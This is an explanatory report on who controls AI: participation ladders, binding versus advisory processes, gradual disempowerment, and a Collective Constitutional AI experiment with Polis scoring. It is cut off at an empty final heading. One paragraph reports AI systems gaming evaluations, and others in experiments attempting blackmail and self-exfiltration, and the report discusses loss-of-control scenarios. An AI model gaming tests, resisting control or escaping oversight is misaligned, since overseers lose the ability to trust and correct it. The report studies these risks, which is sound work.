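# Controlling AI through institutions and public participation

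## What it can mean to control AI

Research on controlling artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns how to engineer systems that do what their designers or users intend. A smaller body of work in law, political theory and computer science concerns who may decide what aims AI systems have, what rules they follow, what they are used for and how fast companies develop them, and who can enforce those decisions.

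In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company installs a model that draws up its shifts. Management wants the lowest wage bill that still gets the parcels out on time, and the model achieves this. It follows every instruction and makes no errors, so an engineer who inspected it would find nothing to fix. But the packers now learn on Sunday evening whether they work on Monday, and nobody asked them about the change.

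Whether the system obeys is a separate question from whom it obeys. Here it does obey, but it obeys management and not the packers. A model's developer and its users can also differ in how much control they have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system aligned to its developer may refuse a user's instruction, which leaves the user with less control. A further question is who decides what gets built, and how fast. The warehouse company chose to buy the system, but an AI developer trained the underlying model on its own timetable, and the managers had about as much influence over that developer as the packers had over the managers.

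Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that even long discussions of losing control often fail to establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition control always belongs to somebody, so "the scheduling model is under control" is incomplete unless we specify who has control. Management controls the shifts, and the packers have lost some control over their week, although no AI has gained any.

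The rest of this report uses four terms repeatedly. *Technical alignment* means methods that make an AI system behave as its designers or users intend. *Institutional control* is power over AI that people hold through laws, contracts, votes, boards or regulators rather than through the system's design. *Participation* means taking part in a decision about AI as a member of the public, a worker or a representative of either. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including loss of control to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The warehouse is far from that situation, because somebody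 there is firmly in charge. But some writers also fear a gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over economies and states as AI replaces them.

### Four questions

A claim that the public or the staff "has a say" over an AI system is vague unless it is clear which decision is at stake, who takes part, at what stage, and what happens if the outcome is ignored.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads chest scans and flags the urgent ones, and announces that patients helped to choose it. The patients may have helped decide whether to buy such a system at all, how many cancers it may miss in exchange for fewer false alarms, or only the wording of the waiting-room leaflet. The press office may have picked them, or a patients' association may have elected them, but neither group includes the radiologists who must use the system. Patients can change what sellers offer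 if they are involved before the hospital invites bids, but they can only comment once it has signed. If the board buys a system that misses more cancers than the patients' limit allows, there may be no consequences, or a regulator may cancel the purchase.

Not every decision needs to be handed over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for doing so is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, for better or worse, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of asking them. The limit on missed cancers meets all three conditions, but the leaflet probably does not.

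Two sources suggest that developers mostly build AI models without outside help, though they differ on when participation usually happens. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline practitioners to influence an AI system, and recorded every stage at which they took part. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in 9. The catalogue is curated and draws heavily on English- and German-language sources, so it cannot show how common participation is. *Participatory AI* (2025) summarises research, based on published papers and interviews with practitioners, which found that most participation comes after developers have settled the core architecture. The findings may differ because Mushkani excluded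 projects in which participants had no influence on decisions and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian settings.

### Advisory and binding processes

The last of the four questions separates advisory processes from binding ones. A decision-maker may ignore the result of an advisory process, but if it ignores the result of a binding one, it faces a sanction from a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract.

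The classic treatment of this difference is Arnstein (1969). *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* draws on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, on which Arnstein had advised the government. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or correct people's attitudes. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because citizens may listen, speak or even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share or hold that right only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say over a programme, typically through a clear majority of seats. Under citizen control,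 they govern the programme outright.

New Haven, Connecticut, had examples from both halves of the ladder. At a public meeting on the city's grant proposal, which residents had no part in drafting, officials called for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. The residents then demanded control, and their neighbourhood corporation got $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant and eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to do so. The city council kept a final veto even in these cities, so by Arnstein's criteria no Model City reached the top rung.

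Arnstein treated the ladder as a simplification. She wrote that real life might need 150 rungs and that neither the citizens nor the officials form a single bloc. She also took seriously the objections to community control, including that it costs more, is less efficient and can let new opportunists replace the old ones. One of her own cases shows that consultation can improve a decision. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the overpriced local stores also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the residents would have had no recourse if the planners had chosen not to listen.

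*The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of the ladder when they create no enforceable right of influence. *Participatory AI* describes a 2023 review that applied the ladder to recent scholarship on participatory AI and found that most of it informed or consulted people but seldom gave them a share of control.

Ovadya and colleagues built the Democracy Levels framework, a scale specifically for AI that is modeled partly on the autonomy levels of self-driving cars. It tracks how much decision-making power passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic if its participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. The examples below apply the framework to the invented hospital.

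| Level | What it requires | The limit on missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone. | The board sets the limit. |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask. | Patients recommend a limit and the board makes of it what it likes. |
| L2 | The process yields a fully specified decision, which the authority must carry out unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. | The patients' limit applies unless the board can invoke a ground for veto that it had already laid down. |
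| L3 | The decision binds the authority, which has no veto if the decision is feasible and within the agreed remit. | The patients' limit applies. |
| L4 | The authority commits in advance to start a binding process automatically whenever a given condition arises. | Every new scan-reading system triggers a new panel. |
| L5 | A system of democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decides when and how to hold such processes. | The patients' bodies decide when a panel meets and how it works. |

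At L2, the authority can still say no, as it can at L1, but only under a rule that existed before it saw the answer.

One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is at L4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind the company, and at L1 for its broader policy advice. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a body can have binding force without being very democratic, and moving up a level with a poor process can lock in a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge quality separately from level. They ask, for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself technically and legally.

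Whether a process can bind a company probably deserves more weight than one line in a long checklist. Any company can announce an L3 process on its website, but the process is only advisory if no court, regulator or contract partner can act when the company breaks its commitment.

### Alignment and collective control

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as one component of what it calls *collective control*, which also covers who participates at which stages, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input influences the outcome. Alignment is easy to mistake for a kind of public control because developers already train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

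One approach is to apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, to each stage of making an AI system where people have a legitimate interest in the choice. Alignment is only one of these stages. The first is deciding whether anyone should build a system for a given use at all. Later stages include collecting and labelling data, choosing the architecture and training objectives, training values into the model, deciding whether to deploy it, and choosing the sources and principles that guide it once it is running.

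A small formal model shows what goes missing when it is the only stop. Treat the AI system as a function *f*. It takes an input *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, and returns an output *Y*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

The company that builds the system is not among the stakeholders, since it decides what *f* is. Suppose the preferences make no difference, so that *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *f*(*X*). Such a system passes one of the most basic tests for a voting rule, equal treatment of all voters, because it ignores all of them. Many current systems are like this. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that one might call this an even more extreme form of dictatorship than a rule that always follows the same voter. The warehouse model is an example, because the packers' preferences appear nowhere in its formula, and it could still score perfectly on alignment with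 management.

The paper is conceptual and does not test any procedure on real people. It leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and how non-experts could form useful views on technical choices. It also concedes that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard the public altogether in decisions about architecture.

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that most AI governance is already "subpolitical", a term from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Under the usual accountability procedures and technical standards, the debate is confined to data scientists, standards bodies and professional interest groups. They may argue well about how accurate or fair a system should be, but their procedures seldom address whether child protection, say, should use such systems at all. Accountability also comes too late for people already harmed, and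 it focuses on blame for individual decisions. After an error-prone fraud-detection system in Kentucky was withdrawn, social work remained automated and deskilled, and holding the designers accountable would not have reversed that.

The paper sets out two remedies. "Weak" democratic control covers only the state's own use of AI and requires transparency about each system, specific legislation to authorise it and a supervisor independent of the executive. "Strong" control also covers private systems and gives affected people power through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. The paper leaves fairly open whether members are chosen by lottery or as representatives of particular groups, but their decisions must be binding. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that participation otherwise achieves little and may become a cynical way of disposing of people's concerns. Heyond the objection that the public does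 not understand AI, the proposal does not require anyone to vote on accuracy metrics. People would question experts and then decide on values and binding rules, although the experts could capture the assembly if they faced no rivals.

The argument is weaker on which powers the public should hold. Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes operating a technology, deciding who uses it in a given workplace, setting constraints on its design, permitting or prohibiting uses, and deciding what anyone may produce. In the paper's view, the public should mainly govern permitted uses and sometimes the workplace, while control over production is typically too hard because many kinds of model can be built with only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. That holds for a simple fraud classifier but not for the most capable general-purpose models, and the paper itself notes that training large language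 models takes so much computing power that it suits a market of a few big firms. This matters for existential risk because a rule about permitted uses assumes that people can still stop the system after someone has built it, which is in doubt.

### The case for technical work

Voting cannot make an unreliable AI system reliable. If the hospital's scan reader misses tumours because of something it learned in training, a unanimous decision by a panel of patients at L5 will not correct the fault. Supporters of institutional control mostly accept this. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that alignment does not settle what gives anyone the right to set a system's objectives, and that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, much as social media platforms did even though they gave people far more access to an audience. But Abiri grants that law cannot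 substitute for safety. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly separates the normative problem of which values an AI system should have from the technical problem of giving effect to them, and reports that methods for the technical part have had mixed results. An assembly can answer the normative question, but its answer will not change how the system behaves until engineers can implement it.

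Institutions also depend on technical work for evidence. A panel that sets a limit needs a test of whether a system meets it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI systems that find loopholes in evaluations are now a leading concern among evaluation designers, and the loopholes make test results less trustworthy. In controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, systems have also attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. Even a regulator with full legal powers might approve a dangerous model because it scored well.

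People can vote to keep an unreliable AI system out of a hospital, or to hold it back until the tests improve. This requires people with the power to refuse and a rule that puts the burden of proof on the seller, but no engineering breakthrough. The power to refuse may matter more for highly capable systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that an unaligned system might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are sufficient, but researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for highly capable systems. If none would, and alignment is not ready either, the remaining safeguard is a decision not to build these systems yet, which engineers cannot provide by technical means.

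## The argument that AI could make institutions stop serving people

When the public refuses an AI system, it relies on governments, courts and companies to act on the refusal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these institutions could gradually lose their reasons to do so. The paper, which first circulated in January 2025, introduced the idea of *gradual disempowerment* and applies it to economies, states and culture. They argue that this could happen without an AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in ability, and that it would still be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence.

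### Why institutions need people

People control institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because institutions have always needed human participation to function. An employer that treats its staff badly enough loses them. A government that ruins its citizens collects less tax and struggles to find soldiers. Culture has been limited in a similar way, since a creed that stops its followers from working or eating tends to disappear along with them.

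AI weakens this hold by doing the work that people did. A firm that replaces its clerks with AI can undercut a rival that keeps them, so the rival has to follow, even if its managers would rather not. Armies, ministries and media companies face similar pressure. Competition therefore rewards the institutions that stop depending on people first. *Position* adds that AI may pursue an institution's existing aims more powerfully, including aims that already served people badly.

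The pressure could start before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while people still nominally do it.

Losses in one domain then make the others harder to defend. When wages shrink, unions and political parties have less money to oppose the next round of automation. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to restrain them, and if AI systems write most of what people read, voters may come to see restraint as backward. The researcher Tom Davidson asked why, if the three domains reinforce one another and mostly serve people now, they would not help one another stay that way. The best answer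 is probably that competition pushes all three away from serving people. The argument then depends heavily on how fierce the competition is, which nobody has measured.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning each AI system would solve the problem. In the hypothetical warehouse, the model did exactly what management wanted, and the packers still lost control of their week. In a forum reply to Davidson, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit explains that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wishes reasonably well, the argument still holds, because every company could own such a system and still be forced by competition into choices it would not otherwise make. The argument fails if "aligned" means that a system carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but such a system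 would be much harder to build.

The same problem is more severe in government, and it can arise without any malfunction. An AI system aligned with the state as an institution could leave ministers with nothing to do but sign its decisions. A system aligned with the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

### What a strike costs the state

A hypothetical example shows how much leverage people could lose. A small state collects $100 million a month, $80 million from taxes on wages and $20 million from taxes on companies. Half the workforce goes on strike for a month. The strikers earn nothing and pay no tax, which costs the state $40 million. Companies run at half speed, which costs it another $10 million.

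Some years later AI does most of the work. The state still collects $100 million, but only $10 million of it comes from wages. Half of the remaining workers go on strike, the automated companies carry on as before, and the state loses $5 million.

| Over one month | 80% of revenue from wages | 10% of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|
| Half the workers strike | State loses $50 million | State loses $5 million |
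| Half the workers keep working but withhold their tax | State loses $40 million | State loses $5 million |
| A policy raises all wages by 10% | State gains $8 million | State gains $1 million |

Suppose the strikers want a concession that would cost the state $20 million. In the first case, the government saves money by giving in before the strike is two weeks old. In the second, the strikers have to go four months without pay before the strike costs the government as much as the concession. The bottom row of the table may matter more in ordinary years, when nobody is on strike. A government that gains $8 million a month from better-paid citizens has a strong reason to build schools and clinics, but that reason is much weaker in the second case, where the gain is an eighth as large.

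The share of revenue from wages is only part of the story, however. Let *s* be that share and *q* the proportion of workers who strike. Let *d* be 1 if company taxes fall in proportion to the strike and 0 if they do not fall at all. The proportion of its revenue that the state loses is then

*L* = *q* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*]

With *s* at 10% and *d* at 0, a strike by half the workers cuts the state's revenue by 5%. But if the automated companies still need electricians and technicians, and half of them join the strike and halve production, *d* is 1 and the state loses 50%, as much as it did before automation. A small group of workers whom the companies still need could therefore keep the leverage that the rest of the population has lost. They might use it for everyone's benefit or only for their own. A tax revolt can't preserve leverage in this way, because people can withhold only the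 tax they owe.

### The US labour share

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The fall looks like the early part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the figures do not show that AI caused it.

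Most of the decline came before current AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said that workers' share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Barr used a different measure, which stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, so the gap between the two figures is not a three-point drop in one quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a series for businesses outside farming that fell 12.5 points, from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of those points had usually been lost well before companies had chatbots to deploy.

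AI may still have contributed to the most recent part of the fall. But workers' share of income also falls when profits rise and nobody loses a job, as could happen if an investment boom greatly increased chip makers' profits. To separate these causes, economists would have to compare firms or industries that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Even then, they could not tell from workers' share of income whether employers could manage without those workers, which is what matters for the argument.

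### Law, elections and habit

States already spend a great deal on people whose work they do not need. Pensioners receive money and medical care because the law entitles them to it, because they vote, and because most people think it right. So institutions must have other reasons to serve people besides needing their work. That need still plays some part, since other people's wages pay for the pensions.

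Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can get revenue from oil instead of from their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have leverage can apparently survive the loss of some of it. The comparison is limited because oil never replaced Norway's police officers, judges or soldiers.

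Law also depends on human participation. A court order has force because officials carry it out, and a government that wants to defy the court needs many officials to go along. If AI systems did the officials' work, the government would need far fewer people to agree. Elections have the same weakness, since somebody has to make the losers leave office. Law, votes and norms are real protections, but AI could weaken them by replacing the people who enforce them.

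Kulveit also doubts that those who hold formal power keep real control. British officials have collected customs duties in the King's name for centuries, but the King no longer has much say over the duties or how the money is used. Another participant in the exchange objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. By this account, the parallel for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and a surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the traditional fear about AI. The objection makes a smooth, unnoticed transition less plausible, but it is less reassuring about formal power, since the kings had plenty of it and still lost control.

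In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Davidson therefore expects that either AI will be misaligned or a small elite will end up with the power. He guesses that a world where developers solve technical alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

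On the economic point, Kulveit replies that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to rely less on them. Another reply in the thread compares a worker who loses her savings but can still earn a living with a pensioner who loses her pension and may starve. Davidson's point that elites might keep control seems stronger. But if a few hundred people held all the power permanently, nearly everyone else would still have lost control, though to other people rather than to AI.

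One objection is that such a loss of influence might not be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post that announced the paper, pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people generally do not regret this. But aristocrats lost their privileges to a wider public whose rights they could share, whereas people who lost their influence to AI systems might have no such group to join.

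The claim that a loss of influence would lead to an existential catastrophe also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people hand authority to AI, then lose meaningful agency, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. The first step can happen without the other two. A hospital may let AI read all of its scans and can still reverse that decision if it keeps its radiologists, its right to cancel the contract and a board that decides every year whether to continue. The danger would come later, if the radiologists had retired, no rival system existed and the board could no longer judge what it was approving.

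### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. The paper examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička accuses both of technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic while society merely adjusts. Both scenarios include feedback, but only feedback that makes things worse.

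Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could lead to other outcomes. People act on what they believe, so a false rumour can cause a run that ruins a sound bank, and a widely believed warning about AI could cause the resistance that proves it wrong. People also organise against new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and opponents of AI have already tried hunger strikes and union bargaining. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. But people whose living depends on AI could form a bloc to defend it.

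Jedlička thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union's employment protections may help it absorb job losses, and China's Communist Party can restrict how companies deploy AI there. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, which could happen before that AI exists.

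The critique is convincing that the change need not be smooth. It is less convincing as a reason to expect a good outcome, because resistance can fail, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in charge. In the invented state above, the same strike costs ten times as much before automation as after it. The outcome therefore depends on whether people resist while ignoring them is still expensive, and Jedlička offers no way to estimate this. One campaign strategy relies on this timing and aims to turn early job losses into support for a ban. National differences can also help or hurt, since a country that slows down may have to compete with one that does not.

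Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Jedlička, who says their paper mentions revolt only briefly and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. They discussed a related question with Davidson, who argued that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and respond to it, with AI's help. One of the paper's co-authors answered that leaders may understand the problem and still accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Leaders who refuse may fall behind those who accept. Davidson is right that people would be most motivated to act when they were about to lose everything, but by then they might have very little bargaining power left.

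### Who decides which risks are worth taking

Even if the public has plenty of leverage, others may already have defined the danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk, including what counts as a catastrophe and what people should sacrifice to avoid one. Both worked at leading research centres in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge. They developed the argument in a revised version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

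They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value transforming human beings into something with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that, for some choices, effects on the distant future matter most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk reflects this outlook, because it includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. On that definition, a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Later definitions refer more neutrally to humanity's "potential", but applying them still requires someone to decide which potential matters.

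The choice of values affects which policies seem justified. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, or ten billion. The policy could then seem justified even if it killed a billion people alive today. Most people would probably reject that trade, and Cremer and Kemp think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a diverse group of citizens would even consider it.

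Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the field is unrepresentative varies in quality. They report that its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from very rich donors. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Their figures on transhumanists are weaker. They come from a 2007 survey of one association, in which 90% of respondents were men, and show little about today's risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they argue that relying on one such view is risky when so much is uncertain.

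AI is one of their examples. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks it as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years. Yet the book recommends research on building advanced AI safely rather than measures to delay it, stop it or put it under democratic control. Someone who accepted Ord's estimate of the danger but didn't see slower progress as a catastrophe might well choose differently.

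Cremer and Kemp give three reasons to hand more of these decisions to the public. First, human survival is everyone's concern, so excluding people from decisions about it requires a very good argument. Second, diverse groups make better judgements. Third, citizens can block extreme measures. They worry that governments would use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The threat of nuclear war, for instance, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has proposed constant worldwide surveillance as a possible defence against dangerous inventions. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies and a wider pool of citizens to approve policies like these before anyone adopts them.

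One objection is that the public may neglect catastrophes that are rare or have never happened, such as human extinction, because voters have everyday concerns like paying bills. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and people often become more concerned after studying an issue together. Critics even complain that the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

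This reply answers the charge of indifference better than the charge of poor judgement. People who fear both a modest risk and a grave one may still focus on the lesser one. The examples also all involve technologies the public had discussed for decades. An unfamiliar failure in an AI system might get no attention until a specialist explained it.

The claim that diverse groups judge better is also weaker than it seems. It rests partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. Their model assumes that members can recognise a better answer when somebody proposes it. That is plausible when a group is choosing a route through a city, but much less so when it is judging whether an untested AI system will accept being shut down.

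Risk researchers advise governments, and Cremer and Kemp point out that a British prime minister and the UN secretary-general have both taken up the researchers' ideas. This weakens the possible objection that scholars only write papers and do not govern anyone. A more serious difficulty is that nearly everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad, as Cremer and Kemp largely accept. Wider participation may add little when the only question is how likely an AI system is to kill everyone. It adds more when people must decide how much growth, medical progress or privacy to give up for a lower risk, since no expert can settle that for them.

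### What each argument predicts

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect people's influence over AI to depend on what companies and governments still need from them. Workers whom an employer cannot yet replace would win binding terms, while members of the public whom a company invites to comment would get advisory roles. Contracts would become weaker at each renewal as AI took over more of the work, and the companies under the most competitive pressure would drop their safeguards first. A legal right that continued to restrain a company long after the company had stopped needing the people who held it would be evidence against the argument.

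If Cremer and Kemp are right, a representative group of citizens with enough time and evidence would reject some risks that developers and specialists accept, and companies would behave more cautiously when such a group's decisions were binding on them. If the citizens instead accepted much the same risks as the specialists, letting them decide might still be fairer, but it would not make anyone safer.

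## Asking the public what rules a model should follow

A *model specification* is a written statement of how a developer wants its AI model to behave. It may include rules such as admitting uncertainty, staying neutral in party politics or refusing to help with weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Each company has asked about a thousand people how its models should behave. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these people should have had only an advisory role.

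### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited members of the public to write a constitution and then trained a model on it. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Further training then rewards the model for giving the kind of answer the judge picks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers that developers otherwise rely on.

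For the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, though its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented people who already knew something about the technology, whereas only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

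The participants used Polis, an online tool where people submit statements of up to 140 characters and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes the tool as a form of survey research. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

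The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution would not give the model a way to report crimes. That is a fair technical reason, but it shows how narrow the question was, since the researchers would presumably also have excluded a statement that Anthropic should stop building larger models.

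### How Polis scores a statement

If the researchers had simply kept the statements with the most votes, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every point. Polis is designed to prevent this. It places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. For each group, it estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member would agree with a statement, and it multiplies these estimates together. If *A* members of a group agree out of *V* who vote, the group's estimate is

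(*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the added numbers. They give a group that has not yet voted on a statement a score of 1/2 instead of 0/0, which is undefined. They also keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme score.

Suppose there is a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
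|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 4 | 74% | 71/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 50 | 14 | 64% | 51/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.42 |

X has ten more supporters than Y, but Y wins because so few people in the smaller group agree with X. The result depends on how the tool draws the groups. If it had put all 100 people into one group, X would have won with a score of 75/102, or about 0.74, to Y's 0.64. A statement with 85% support in every group also scores lower when there are more groups, about 0.72 with two and 0.52 with four. A minority that is too small or scattered to form a group gets no protection.

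Polis found two groups in the experiment, with 708 and 386 members (1,094 in total, somewhat more than the reported sample). The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a document of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which neither X nor Y would have reached. Since no group's estimate can be higher than 1, a statement needed an estimated 72% support in both groups to be included. The process therefore required more agreement than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests in describing it as a kind of majority rule.

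However, agreement was fairly easy to get. The median statement scored 0.70, perhaps because few people object to a respectful or honest chatbot. They might have disagreed more if forced to choose between honesty and kindness, but the researchers left such conflicts for the model to settle. Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became the principle quoted above.

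### How the public's model compared

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

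The two models were about equally able. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Hired raters who talked to both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 points in a second rating, which on the usual scale means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this rating harmlessness in their text but harmfulness in their table of results, so it is unclear which model did better.

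The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test called BBQ, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the text provided. For example, if a story mentions an old man and a young man and the question asks which of them was forgetful, a biased model picks the old man. The improvement fits the public's emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

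When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model refused more often on questions of political opinion, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group's views, from very conservative to very liberal.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also warn that their method does not cover public input into how a company is run or governed, and could distract from that question. Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, released in 2024.

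### OpenAI's survey

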